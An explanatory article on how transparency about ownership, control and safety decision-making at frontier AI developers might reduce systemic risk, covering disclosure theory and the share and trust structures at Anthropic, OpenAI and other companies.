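# Transparency of Corporate Governance at AI Developers and Its Role in Reducing Risk

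## What governance transparency covers

Governance transparency is the disclosure of who owns and controls a company, how it makes important decisions, who oversees safety and which internal rules bind its staff. The company may disclose this to the public or only to a narrower audience, such as a government regulator. The idea comes from company law, where it protects investors who do not run the business. More recently, researchers and lawmakers have applied it to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

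The concern here, unlike an investor's, is systemic risk, meaning harm across a whole society or economy, such as disrupted infrastructure or mass casualties, rather than harm to one user. A small number of people inside a handful of firms decide whether to train a model that might add to that risk, and whether to release it. Everyone else bears much of the consequence and mostly cannot see how those people decide. The central question is whether knowing who runs a company, and how, makes its technology safer. It may not, because a company could publish its entire organisation chart and still release something dangerous, while a secretive one might be careful.

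### Boards, votes and owners

A corporation is a legal person, separate from the shareholders who own it. Shareholders do not manage the company. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, section 141(a) of the Delaware Code's *Board of directors* provisions gives the board the job of managing the company's business or directing the people who do. The notes in Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 141*, a legal teaching text, describe this as perhaps the single most important rule in corporate law. In practice, the board appoints a chief executive to run the company day to day, and it can delegate nearly all of its own authority to committees of directors.

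Shareholders' main power is the vote. They elect the directors, by default for one-year terms, as the Delaware Court of Chancery explained in *Roven v. Cotter*. A company can instead stagger the terms so that only some seats come up for election each year, which slows attempts to replace the board.

The rule about boards has an exception that matters a good deal for AI developers. A company's founding charter (in Delaware, the certificate of incorporation) may assign the board's powers to someone else. An outsider therefore can't tell who is in charge just from knowing who sits on the board.

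A shareholder's voting power can also differ from their share of ownership. Suppose a founder holds 10 shares with ten votes each, and outside investors hold 90 shares with one vote each. The founder owns a tenth of the company but casts 100 of its 190 votes, about 53%. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Principles of Corporate Governance* (2015), the main international standard in this field, covers other devices with a similar effect, such as pyramids of holding companies and agreements that require a group of small shareholders to vote as a block. Anthropic has gone further by creating a class of shares that lets a trust elect directors.

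The name on a share register can also mislead, because it may belong to a bank or holding company acting for someone else. The beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls the interest, whoever formally holds it. Some countries keep a central register of beneficial owners. Where none exists, the OECD recommends that at least regulators and enforcement agencies, or the courts, be able to identify them.

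Company law also determines whose interests directors must serve. Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation must seek to maximise its long-term value for stockholders, and may consider other people's interests only as a means to that end. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors have a wider duty. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions require them to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the company's charter.

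A Delaware court ruled on this difference in July 2026. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) describes the case. MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation short of cash, had accepted a deal that let two of its lenders raise their combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%, and other stockholders sued. In an ordinary company, directors who hand over control must pursue the highest value reasonably available for stockholders. The court held that directors of a public benefit corporation have no such duty, because it would contradict the balancing that the statute requires, and dismissed the claim. A director of such a company who makes an informed and disinterested decision is safe from challenge unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it.

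So the form allows directors to put safety ahead of price but does little to make them do so. The people who would gain from the stated public benefit cannot sue over it. Only stockholders can, and they must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, either 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Outsiders also get little information. A public benefit corporation must report to its stockholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its stated benefit, but the Delaware Code does not require it to publish that report unless its own charter or bylaws do. Greco and Guarnera advise boards to record in their minutes how they weighed each interest. Those minutes would be the best evidence of what the status means in practice, but companies do not usually publish them.

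### Four kinds of information

Ownership and control rights determine who can overrule everyone else. The OECD's list of disclosures for ordinary companies fits AI developers with little change. It covers major shareholders and beneficial owners, special voting rights, agreements among shareholders, and the directors, including their other board seats and how the company selected them. It also covers material deals with parties who have influence over the company, which is relevant when an investor also sells the developer computing power.

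A second kind of information is how the company makes its separate decisions to train a model, to use it and to release it. Use includes internal deployment, meaning use within the company that made the model. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes risk governance as "who does what" and "who verifies how it is done". Drawing on practice in other industries, it makes a senior manager responsible for each risk, sets go/no-go rules in advance, and gives staff a quick way to report changes in the level of risk. A useful disclosure would also show whether anyone can make a decision alone. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) proposes that at least two people make any critical decision about development or deployment.

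Governance transparency also covers the people and bodies that oversee safety, which might include a risk committee of the board, a chief risk officer or an outside trust. An outsider can learn little from their titles, and would want to know whether the committee can stop a release or only advise on it, who can dismiss its members, and whether they see the test results before or after the decision. Campos and colleagues argue that a chief risk officer should challenge the managers who take risks but not make those decisions personally, to avoid a conflict of interest. An outsider cannot tell from the job title whether a developer has set up the role this way.

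In 2023, Schuett and colleagues looked for board risk committees, chief risk officers and internal audit teams at the leading AI companies. They reported that, based on public information, the companies did not "seem" to have any. They could not be more definite because outsiders cannot tell whether a safeguard is missing or just unpublished.

The last kind covers internal rules on audit, incidents and staff complaints. An internal audit team can investigate any process in the company, and it reports to the board so that the managers it investigates cannot suppress its findings. Incident rules determine which accidents and near misses staff must report, and to whom. Complaint rules determine whether employees can raise concerns anonymously and what protection they receive. According to Campos and colleagues, such rules matter in practice because incentives to report good news at each level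 of a hierarchy can leave senior management with a small fraction of what it needs to know. They add that without regular independent checks, risk processes can quickly become "purely performative".

### Models and the companies behind them

AI developers already publish a fair amount about their models. A model card describes a model and its intended use, and a datasheet describes a set of training data. *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (Cihon, Schuett and Baum, 2021) mentions both as documents that managers can require. Publishing test results and details of training data is model transparency, whereas governance transparency concerns how the company itself is governed.

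Suppose a developer tests a new model and finds that it can write working attack code for most of the software flaws in a test set. Outsiders learn from the score what the model can do, and from a governance disclosure who may release it despite that score. At one company, the chief executive might decide alone after hearing non-binding advice from a safety committee. At another, two executives might have to agree, and a board committee could still block the release. The same score may well lead to different outcomes at the two companies.

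Someone who knew only about a developer's governance would also lack important information. They would know who makes decisions, but not whether testing had found anything alarming or whether the test was any good. Some documents cover both governance and the model. A safety framework, for example, sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The capability thresholds belong to model transparency, while the passages on who declares a threshold crossed and who may waive the response belong to governance transparency.

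Having a safeguard is also different from disclosing it. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) lists "risk-focused governance structures" and "transparent governance structures" as separate measures. The first means having the risk committee, the ethics board and the internal auditors, while the second means disclosing how the company makes decisions. A developer could have a strong committee without disclosing it, or describe a weak one at length.

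### The public, a regulator or an auditor

Uuk and colleagues define governance transparency narrowly, as telling a regulator how the company makes its high-stakes decisions about developing and deploying models. Their definition does not include disclosing ownership or informing the public. Yet they cite an earlier survey by Schuett and colleagues as the source for the measure, and that survey proposed that companies make *public* statements about these decisions. The two surveys therefore rated different measures.

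How much a company will reveal depends partly on who receives the information. Competitors and lawyers can both read what it publishes. The OECD accepts that companies should not have to disclose information that may endanger their competitive position, unless investors need it to make decisions and avoid being misled. At a workshop that Schuett and colleagues held alongside their survey, participants worried that risks a company had identified and disclosed could serve as evidence in lawsuits against it. Both concerns push companies to keep public statements general and cautious, but they can give a regulator the details in confidence.

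The audience for a disclosure also affects who can act on it. A public statement reaches employees, who know whether it is true, as well as journalists, customers and legislators, but most of these people cannot demand more information. A regulator may be able to, but if the company discloses only to the regulator, nobody else can tell whether officials read the disclosure, understood it or acted on it.

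Auditors differ from other recipients because their job is to check what the company tells them. In a third-party audit of governance, an outside body would examine whether the company's claims about its own decision-making are accurate, for instance by comparing the written release procedure with the records of an actual release. The public would then get the auditor's conclusion without seeing the records. Workshop participants thought that such a third party could also voice concerns more freely. These benefits depend on the auditor's independence. Experts commenting on audits of models told Uuk and colleagues that independence was critical, and it matters at least as much when the auditor is examining the management that hired it.

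### From company law to AI

Investors are a fourth recipient, and company law's disclosure rules were written with them in mind. The OECD first adopted its corporate governance principles in 1999 and has revised them three times, most recently in 2023. The principles focus on publicly traded companies and call for disclosure of "material" information, which on one common definition means information that would influence an investor's assessment of the company's value. By that definition, a risk to the public is material only to the extent that it might cost the company money or change an investor's mind. The principles also make a broader claim, which people concerned with AI have taken up, that disclosure can be a powerful tool for influencing how companies behave. Campos and colleagues propose extending the risk section of a listed AI developer's annual report to cover risks to society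 from the company's products.

Research on the corporate governance of AI is young. Cihon, Schuett and Baum believed their 2021 survey was the first on the subject. They defined corporate governance broadly, to include the flow of information inside and outside the company, and looked at what employees, investors, the media and others could do with that information. One of their cases is Project Maven, a US Department of Defense project to classify drone video. Google's management pulled out in 2018 after media coverage and protests by its workers. Information about the contract had reached people who objected to it, though formal disclosure had little to do with the outcome. Cihon, Schuett and Baum also warned that published ethics principles could make a company appear to act in the public interest when it does not.

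In a 2023 survey, Schuett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed that AI companies publish how they make high-stakes decisions. This was one of 50 statements about good practice that they sent to 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society. Of the 51 who replied, 38 answered this statement and 33 agreed with it. The researchers compared this proposal with companies' practice at the time and found that developers had become more open about their views on risk and their strategies for making AI systems safe, but were less open about governance. The few governance disclosures either explained how a company had reached one particular decision or described arrangements for one type of model.

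Schuett and colleagues did not ask their respondents for reasons, so their survey does not show how respondents expected disclosure to help. A year later, Uuk and colleagues did ask their 76 experts for reasons, but told them to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. Much of the difficulty with disclosure lies in meeting those conditions. Both surveys record what experts expect, not whether developers behaved differently after disclosing how they make decisions.

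## How disclosure is supposed to reduce risk

Governance transparency is supposed to reduce risk through a chain of cause and effect. A company discloses something about how it makes decisions. Someone with the power and a reason to act reads and understands the disclosure. The company expects them to act and changes its conduct, which makes serious harm less likely. Suppose a developer discloses that its chief executive can release a model over the objections of its safety committee. A government department that buys the company's models reads this and threatens to cancel its contract. To keep the customer, the company gives the committee a veto, and a year later the committee blocks a model that could have helped someone attack a power grid.

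If any link breaks, the disclosure achieves nothing. If each of five links held 70% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only about 17% of the time. That figure is too low in one respect, because many people can read the same disclosure and only one of them has to act on it.

### The action cycle

Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, call this process an "action cycle". They studied 18 policies that require organisations to disclose specific facts, on subjects from restaurant hygiene to company accounts. In the cycle, people who use the information change what they buy, invest in or campaign for, and the organisations that disclosed it notice and respond. Some managers act before anyone complains, to protect the company's reputation or market share.

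Fung and colleagues distinguish a disclosure policy's effects from its effectiveness, because a policy can change behaviour without doing any good. If customers began asking AI developers whether they had a safety committee, and every developer then set up one with no powers, the disclosure would have had an effect. It would be effective only if the developers' response advanced the policy's aim, which here is to lower systemic risk.

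Fung and colleagues found that people use new information when it helps them get something they want, they can understand it, and it reaches them when and where they make a decision. Los Angeles County makes restaurants post a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window, where customers see it as they decide whether to go in. AI developers have no obvious equivalent place to post information about their governance. A business choosing a model will compare price and performance, and may never open a document about the developer's board.

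Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, conclude that companies should first identify the reader and the decision that reader faces. Investors decide where to put their money, governments make and enforce rules, and researchers plan safety work, so one report is unlikely to serve them all. Benchmark scores may be useful to a researcher but mean little to most investors, who would learn more from knowing which executive and which part of the board are responsible for risk. Both writers have an interest in the subject, since Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which has published draft recommendations on corporate disclosure, and Allison-Hope is a consultant to it. Their advice is still sensible, because a regulator may need the name of the person who can halt a training run, while an investor may only need to know that such a person exists and that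 the sales department cannot overrule them.

### Silence as bad news

Companies might disclose all this without a law, because staying silent could make them look bad. Economists call this argument "unravelling". *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) traces its standard form to papers that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published separately in 1981.

Suppose the safety governance of four developers deserves scores of 80, 60, 40 and 20 out of 100, and outsiders know the scores but not which company has which. If nobody discloses, outsiders assume each company scores the average, 50, so the developer with 80 gains by proving its score. The other three now average 40, so the developer with 60 gains by disclosing too. The last two average 30, so the developer with 40 discloses as well. Outsiders can then work out that the only developer still silent has the score of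 20.

The result depends on strong assumptions, including that disclosure costs nothing, that outsiders can check it, and that they draw the right conclusion from silence. Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that when disclosure is costly, a firm may stay silent even if it isn't the worst. For an AI developer, the costs might include legal exposure or help to a competitor. Suppose they are equivalent to losing 15 points. The developers on 80 and 60 still do better by disclosing. The developer on 40 would be left with 25, so it prefers to stay silent and let outsiders assume 30. Outsiders then can't tell it apart from the worst developer, which is also silent.

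In Ronald Dye's 1985 model, outsiders may not know whether a company has anything to disclose. Suppose many developers are spread evenly over the same four scores, and only an independent review can prove a score. Half of the developers at each level have never commissioned a review, and outsiders cannot tell which half. If the reviewed developers that scored 40 and 20 hide their results, two-thirds of the silent developers have nothing to disclose and average 50, while the other third average 30. Outsiders will therefore assume that a silent developer scores about 43, so a developer that scored 40 does better by hiding its review.

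Dye's problem is familiar in AI. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reports that Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model weeks before publishing information about its safety tests. Until then, outsiders could not tell whether Google had tested the model and was late in publishing the results, or had not tested it at all. Schuett and colleagues had the same problem when they looked for risk committees.

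Unravelling also fails if outsiders cannot check claims. The developer that scores 20 can then claim 80 as easily as the best one can, so a sensible reader ignores both claims. Outsiders can confirm that a company has announced a safety committee, but not whether the chief executive listens to it. Even the best company may keep quiet if disclosure would alarm the public about the whole industry. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette makers, none of which wanted to publicise the long-term harm of smoking, even if its own brand was less harmful. A careful AI developer might hesitate to publish its near misses for the same reason.

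Companies' disclosures look more like selective disclosure than unravelling. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which rates developers on what they publish, found that developers disclosed less about risks than about capabilities. It points out that good test results help sell products. A developer has less to gain commercially from describing how its managers settle disagreements about safety.

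A law can stop companies from staying silent about problems, but it may also make them less willing to look for problems. Dranove and Jin describe research suggesting that a drug company might run fewer studies of side effects if it had to disclose all the findings. Similarly, an AI developer that had to publish every internal audit finding might commission fewer audits, unless the law also required the audits.

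A law cannot easily compel candour. If it requires "a description of governance arrangements", lawyers can write several pages about robust oversight and a culture of responsibility that would fit any AI company. Narrower questions leave less room for boilerplate. The law could require a developer to state who can approve a release, who can block one, and how often anyone did so in the past year. If every developer had to answer in the same format, readers could compare the answers. Comparability is one of the standards that Allison-Hope and Wallace want AI companies to borrow from financial reporting. The law would also need to penalise false answers. In their policy brief *Transparency Policies* (2007), Fung, Graham and colleagues call substantial fines for misreporting essential, because organisations naturally resist revealing the risks they create.

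### Readers and intermediaries

Even a frank disclosure is no use if nobody reads it. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) reviews research on disclosure rules in lending, medicine, consumer contracts and other fields, and concludes that the rules generally fail. It argues that the method itself is flawed because it works only if lawmakers choose the right facts, companies present them clearly, and readers find, understand and weigh them properly. All of these steps are difficult, and most people have neither the time nor the training to do the reader's part.

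Simplifying the documents may not be enough. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) describes a better mortgage form, designed by a US consumer agency, that did well in laboratory tests. But real borrowers receive the form on the day of signing, in a stack of at least 50 forms that often runs to more than a hundred pages. Each new disclosure leaves readers with less attention for the rest.

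This is a serious objection to any plan that depends on ordinary chatbot users studying the developer's board, but it has less force against governance transparency in general. Ben-Shahar and Schneider were writing about standard disclosures meant mainly to protect inexperienced people dealing with experts, such as a patient choosing a treatment. The likely readers of a governance disclosure are officials, analysts, specialist journalists and researchers, who read such documents for a living and can explain them to others. Company accounts already work like this. Fung and colleagues found them too complex for many investors to use unaided, yet counted them among the most effective disclosures they studied, because brokers, analysts and fund managers interpret them.

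Ben-Shahar responds that good intermediaries are largely a substitute for compulsory disclosure and do not need it to do their work. That is true of a magazine that can buy and test a washing machine, but it is less convincing for a company's internal decisions, because outsiders cannot independently obtain and test a developer's release procedure. Dranove and Jin make a similar distinction between raters that can rely on public information and those that need data from the organisations themselves, such as one group that rates American hospitals. Experts on AI governance also need data from the organisations they assess, so they depend on companies' cooperation unless a law compels disclosure or an insider talks.

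### Who could act on it

Regulators have the most direct use for governance information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers know what safety problems arose during development and how their models performed in internal tests, while policymakers often do not. An official who knows which executive approves releases and which committee sees the test results first knows whom to question and what records to request. But the official also needs control over something the company wants. American banks, for example, have to disclose data about their mortgage lending, which community groups use to look for discrimination. Fung and colleagues found that bank executives thought little about these data day to day but became highly sensitive to them when they wanted to merge with another bank, because regulators would then examine their lending record.

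Investors can refuse to buy shares, sell the ones they have, or vote against directors. Votes may count for little where founders or a trust control the board, and disclosure does not change that. Investors without votes still have some influence through the share price, which affects the cost of raising money and the pay of senior managers. This could matter a great deal to a developer that needs outside capital to train its next model. But investors may not want what the public wants. If a company disclosed that its safety committee can delay a product, some investors would be pleased and others would see a threat to revenue. Their pressure favours safety mainly when an accident, a lawsuit or a public backlash would cost the company money.

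Customers have a similar conflict of interest. In *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), an experiment on a market containing good and bad AI systems, people who received partial information about the systems' quality handed fewer decisions to the bad ones than people who received none. But even participants with full information, who could identify a good system with certainty, gave the AI only 57.7% of the problems in the market with the most bad systems. Disclosure therefore helped people avoid bad products but did not lead them to make full use of good ones. The experiment also disclosed information about the products, not the companies behind them. Customers have less reason to avoid a reliable system whose developer takes risks with other people's safety than to avoid one that gives wrong answers. Large customers such as governments could still write governance conditions into their contracts.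 An insurer that covers a developer's liability has a more direct financial reason to care about governance, and could charge more or refuse cover if one person can override every safety check.

A published procedure lets employees point out to a manager that the company is breaking its own rules. If that fails, they can complain to the board or a regulator, or leave. However, Fung and colleagues found that requiring US employers to disclose hazardous chemicals in the workplace had little impact, partly because many workers find it daunting to change jobs or challenge their managers. Sought-after AI researchers can probably do both more easily, as the protests over Project Maven at Google suggest, but they still need protection from retaliation.

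Disclosure lets developers copy their rivals' good practices, and they may feel obliged to. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, suggest that companies want a reputation as "best in class" and may improve when a competitor shows that it is more responsible. A disclosure that revealed how fast a competitor was moving could have the opposite effect.

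Journalists and outside researchers can publicize a disclosure, but they can also misinterpret it. When American factories began disclosing their toxic emissions in pounds, newspapers treated the heaviest emitters as the most dangerous, although a small amount of one chemical can do more harm than a large amount of another. Fung and colleagues found that this coverage encouraged companies to reduce the weight of their emissions rather than the harm they could do. Ranking AI developers by their number of safety committees would invite the same mistake.

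The last group of readers is inside the company, where disclosure can lead to improvements before any outsider reads it. Directors who must approve a public account of how releases work have to find out how they work, and may learn that nobody at the company is sure. After a law required chief executives to sign their companies' toxic emissions reports, some told researchers that they had to consider the total for the first time. Safety staff can also use a disclosure rule to press for changes they already wanted.

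### Published procedures and actual practice

Disclosure may also change conduct by committing a company to what it has published. Charnock and colleagues describe disclosures as a "verifiable record" against which others can judge later claims and practices. If a developer publishes a rule that two executives must approve every release, and one executive later approves a release alone, staff and journalists can identify a definite breach. Without the published rule, they could only question the practice. The risk of embarrassment gives the company a reason to follow the rule, or at least to change it openly.

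Developers do not always change their rules openly. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions of developers' safety frameworks and compared the changes with the companies' own accounts of them. The accounts left 64% of the changes that mattered unclear. This figure includes changes that a company mentioned without explaining what they were or whether they made the rule stricter; 30% were not identified even in general terms. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and companies left 70% of these unclear, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened one.

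These numbers depend on judgement about what counts as a change. An AI system did the first round of coding, Zhu reviewed about a third of the entries individually, and no other person coded them independently. The main categories concern how developers test for danger, and the study reports commitments about governance separately. Still, the study shows a practical weakness in the commitment argument, since a record is useful only if people can see when it changes. Zhu could find the changes because old versions had survived, some only in the Internet Archive. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of recent revisions to its main safety policy, which makes comparison easy. But for a separate compliance document, it lists the changes between versions and has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers cannot check the list.

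A more fundamental objection is that the published procedure may have little to do with what the company does. Sociologists call it "decoupling" when an organisation displays one structure and works by another. If an AI developer's release committee meets only after the chief executive has announced the launch date, an accurate description of the committee could still mislead readers about how the company makes release decisions.

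Zhu considers decoupling as an explanation for the unannounced changes. An innocent alternative is that the people who write the summary of changes do not know about all of them. They would then leave some changes out, but there is no obvious reason why they would leave out more of the unfavourable ones. Weakened commitments were less visible in seven of the eight pairs that Zhu could compare, which fits decoupling better. The evidence is indirect, though, because it comes only from comparing documents and cannot establish whether anyone inside the companies followed either version. A deleted promise may also be easier to overlook than a new one.

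The best response to decoupling is to ask companies what their governance bodies have done, as well as how they are structured. For example, companies could report how many releases a committee considered last year, how many it delayed, and whether anyone overruled it. A company can easily invent a structure on paper, but people who were present can contradict false statements about particular decisions. Transformer's article makes a related case for protecting whistleblowers and bringing in outside auditors, since companies otherwise assess themselves.

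### From better conduct to lower risk

A company may sincerely improve its governance in response to disclosure and remain just as dangerous. For instance, it might give its safety committee a veto and then release a model with dangerous abilities that no test had detected. Better governance reduces risk only where bad decisions were part of the problem and the people with new powers have good enough information to use them. Companies can also report better numbers without improving what the numbers are meant to measure. Fung and colleagues cite research suggesting that some factories achieved "paper reductions" in toxic emissions by changing how they estimated them.

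Critics call the pursuit of openness without real improvement "transparency washing". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) accepts that transparency alone does not guarantee accountability, but argues that public disclosure makes accountability much more likely because governments, the media, civil society and researchers can all work from the same information. This is plausible if at least one of these groups can penalize the company. If none can, wider publicity informs more people without giving them any power over the company.

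Systemic risk poses a further difficulty because disclosure tends to improve some companies more than others. Fung and colleagues argue in their policy brief that transparency suits only problems where such uneven results are acceptable. In their example of leaded petrol, the US Congress could have required labels showing the lead content and let drivers choose, but it banned the product because it decided that no community should have to accept more lead than another. A diner can avoid food poisoning by choosing a restaurant graded A for hygiene, but buying AI from a careful company doesn't protect the customer from a pandemic or power grid failure caused by another company's AI. Disclosure that improved most developers would still reduce the number of chances for something to go wrong, but the developer least moved by public opinion could account for much of the remaining danger.

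## Who owns and controls the company

Until October 2026, outsiders had to piece together who controlled Anthropic from its charter, a few company posts and press reports. The company then applied to sell shares to the public, and American securities law required it to describe its owners, their votes and the limits on their power. It did so in a draft prospectus for investors, the main part of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The final version followed in November. Buyers can sue over material false statements in these documents, so a company has more reason to be accurate in them than in a blog post. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, does not vouch for their contents.

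### Anthropic's five classes of share

An ordinary share gives its holder a vote and a claim on profits. Anthropic has split these rights among five classes of stock, and the public can buy only Class A.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and other shareholders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |
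| F | A holding company owned by the seven co-founders (a single share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (a single share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors, with no general vote | None |

The general vote covers nearly everything shareholders decide, including the election of any director the trust does not choose. The founders would win by 50.1% to 49.9% even if every Class A share were voted against them. Issuing more Class A stock would not give the public a larger share of the vote, because all Class A shares together hold a fixed 49.9%. Anthropic tells buyers that they generally cannot affect any result "regardless of how they vote", in a passage quoted in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from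 Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

The founders' financial stake is much smaller than their voting power. According to Lichtenberg, each of them owns about 240 million Class A shares, or roughly 1.7 billion for all seven. The company's Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of all the stock. That implies a total of around 17 billion shares, so the founders own about a tenth. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their holding. If they all do, they will together own about 2% of the company and still have 50.1% of the general vote.

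Four founders are enough to decide how to cast that vote. If no majority agrees, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so a 60–40 result among Class A holders becomes the overall result. Public shareholders could then decide the outcome, as they could after the founders' share lapses. The share lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days.

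The founders' majority gives them control of only part of the board. Citing the final prospectus, *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the general vote elects three of the seven directors and the trust elects the other four. The trust needs a further approval for one of its four seats. The founders and the trust have power over different decisions, so their powers cannot be added together like shares of one vote. For example, Delaware law normally requires both the board and the shareholders to approve a merger, so the founders could vote one down and the directors elected by the trust could refuse to propose it.

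A trust with the right to elect most of a company's directors may still lack a majority on the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) listed the directors in office on 7 October 2026, a few weeks before the share sale. One of the trust's four seats was vacant, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three elected by other shareholders, and the chief executive could break a tie. A reader who knew only the rule would have thought that the trust's directors held a majority.

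### Overruling the trust

The trust has five seats for trustees, one of them vacant at the time of the prospectus. The existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote and must give advance notice to a committee of Anthropic's board. Terms last one year and can be renewed without limit. When Anthropic announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, it said that trustees hold no equity and take no share of the profits. The other three trustees are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank and a Harvard physicist. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's early account of the arrangement, put AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the current group looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, a judgement anyone can now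 check against the trustees' careers.

People disputed for years whether Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had any real power. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), which the trust's designers published in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, disclosed that a supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would rise over time. The trust agreement itself was not public. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay based on the three public accounts that then existed, argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

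Outsiders did not know what share of the vote was needed to abolish the trust, and this threshold mattered a great deal. Suppose three large investors together held 70% of the shares that counted. They could abolish the trust on their own if the threshold were two-thirds, but if it were 85%, any holder with 16% could block abolition. Outsiders would also have needed to know whether non-voting shares counted towards the threshold, since Amazon and Google held large stakes. The public charter did not settle the matter. According to loops, it contained no way for shareholders to override the trust, and loops concluded that any such mechanism must be in the unpublished agreement.

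Press reports filled some of the gaps. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* revealed the plan for the founders' share, citing unnamed people familiar with it. Four days before the filing, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), in the Swiss business magazine Bilanz, called the trust opaque and said it could stop company decisions. The filing describes a narrower role for the trust. It says the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy, as Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out. The trustees influence the company mainly by choosing directors and giving advice.

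In June, Fortune (2026) was still describing a "kill switch" that let a supermajority of investors overrule the trust. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as giving that power to the founders and employees acting together. The employees' role comes from their Class E shares, which, according to Popular AI, carry votes on specified protections. Since the trust does not run the company, overruling it would presumably mean changing its power over the board. Any change to the structure would need substantial agreement among several parties, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

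If Mowshowitz is right, the danger to the trust now comes from founders and staff rather than outside investors. Outside investors would most likely want to remove the trust if its directors gave up revenue for safety. Founders and staff might oppose it if it tried to remove a chief executive they admired, or if they thought the trustees had misjudged a risk. Employees may also own ordinary shares that would lose value if the company delayed a product, and they work for the people who would be asking for their votes. But they know more than any outside investor about how the company handles danger, and some joined because they cared about it.

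The critics were right that outsiders could not tell how strong the trust was, and the filing shows that it has real power. It can choose most of the board, and neither the public nor Amazon can stop it. Whether trustees would ever remove a director against the founders' wishes depends on a few people's courage. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, called the arrangement a gamble on the trustees' character and noted that the founders had helped to select the first trustees.

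### Other developers

OpenAI also separates profit from control. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the commercial company and can appoint and remove all of its directors. The ownership percentage alone doesn't show this power over the board, which is described in a memorandum of understanding that OpenAI agreed with California's attorney general when the company restructured in October 2025.

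Anthropic's trustees are a separate body from its board, whereas many of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the commercial company, which the Foundation has the power to dismiss. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that in this position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has made some exceptions. Zico Kolter, who chairs its safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the commercial board without a vote. The Foundation also gains financially when the company does, whereas Anthropic's trust has no financial stake.

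These terms may not last. One critic told Fortune that if OpenAI's structure makes it hard to sell shares at a good price, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement. Such a change would affect the Foundation's control more than a fall in its 26% stake would.

At Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and at Meta, founders keep control through shares with ten votes each. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have a little over half the votes at Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% at Meta. Neither company has an outside trust that elects directors, so the founders can replace the whole board. However, they generally lose the extra votes on any share they sell, so their control depends on keeping those shares. Anthropic's founders, by contrast, can give away most of their shares without weakening their control.

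xAI illustrates how easily outsiders can miss a change. Elon Musk's AI company registered in Nevada in 2023 as a public benefit corporation, and had dropped that status by May 2024. The state's records showed the change, but it did not become widely known until August 2025. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI in early 2026, so anyone asking who controls the AI developer must now ask who controls SpaceX. The answer is still Musk. But a parent company that also launches rockets and sells satellite internet can report on all of its businesses together, and an investor who objects to the AI business has to sell out of the rockets as well.

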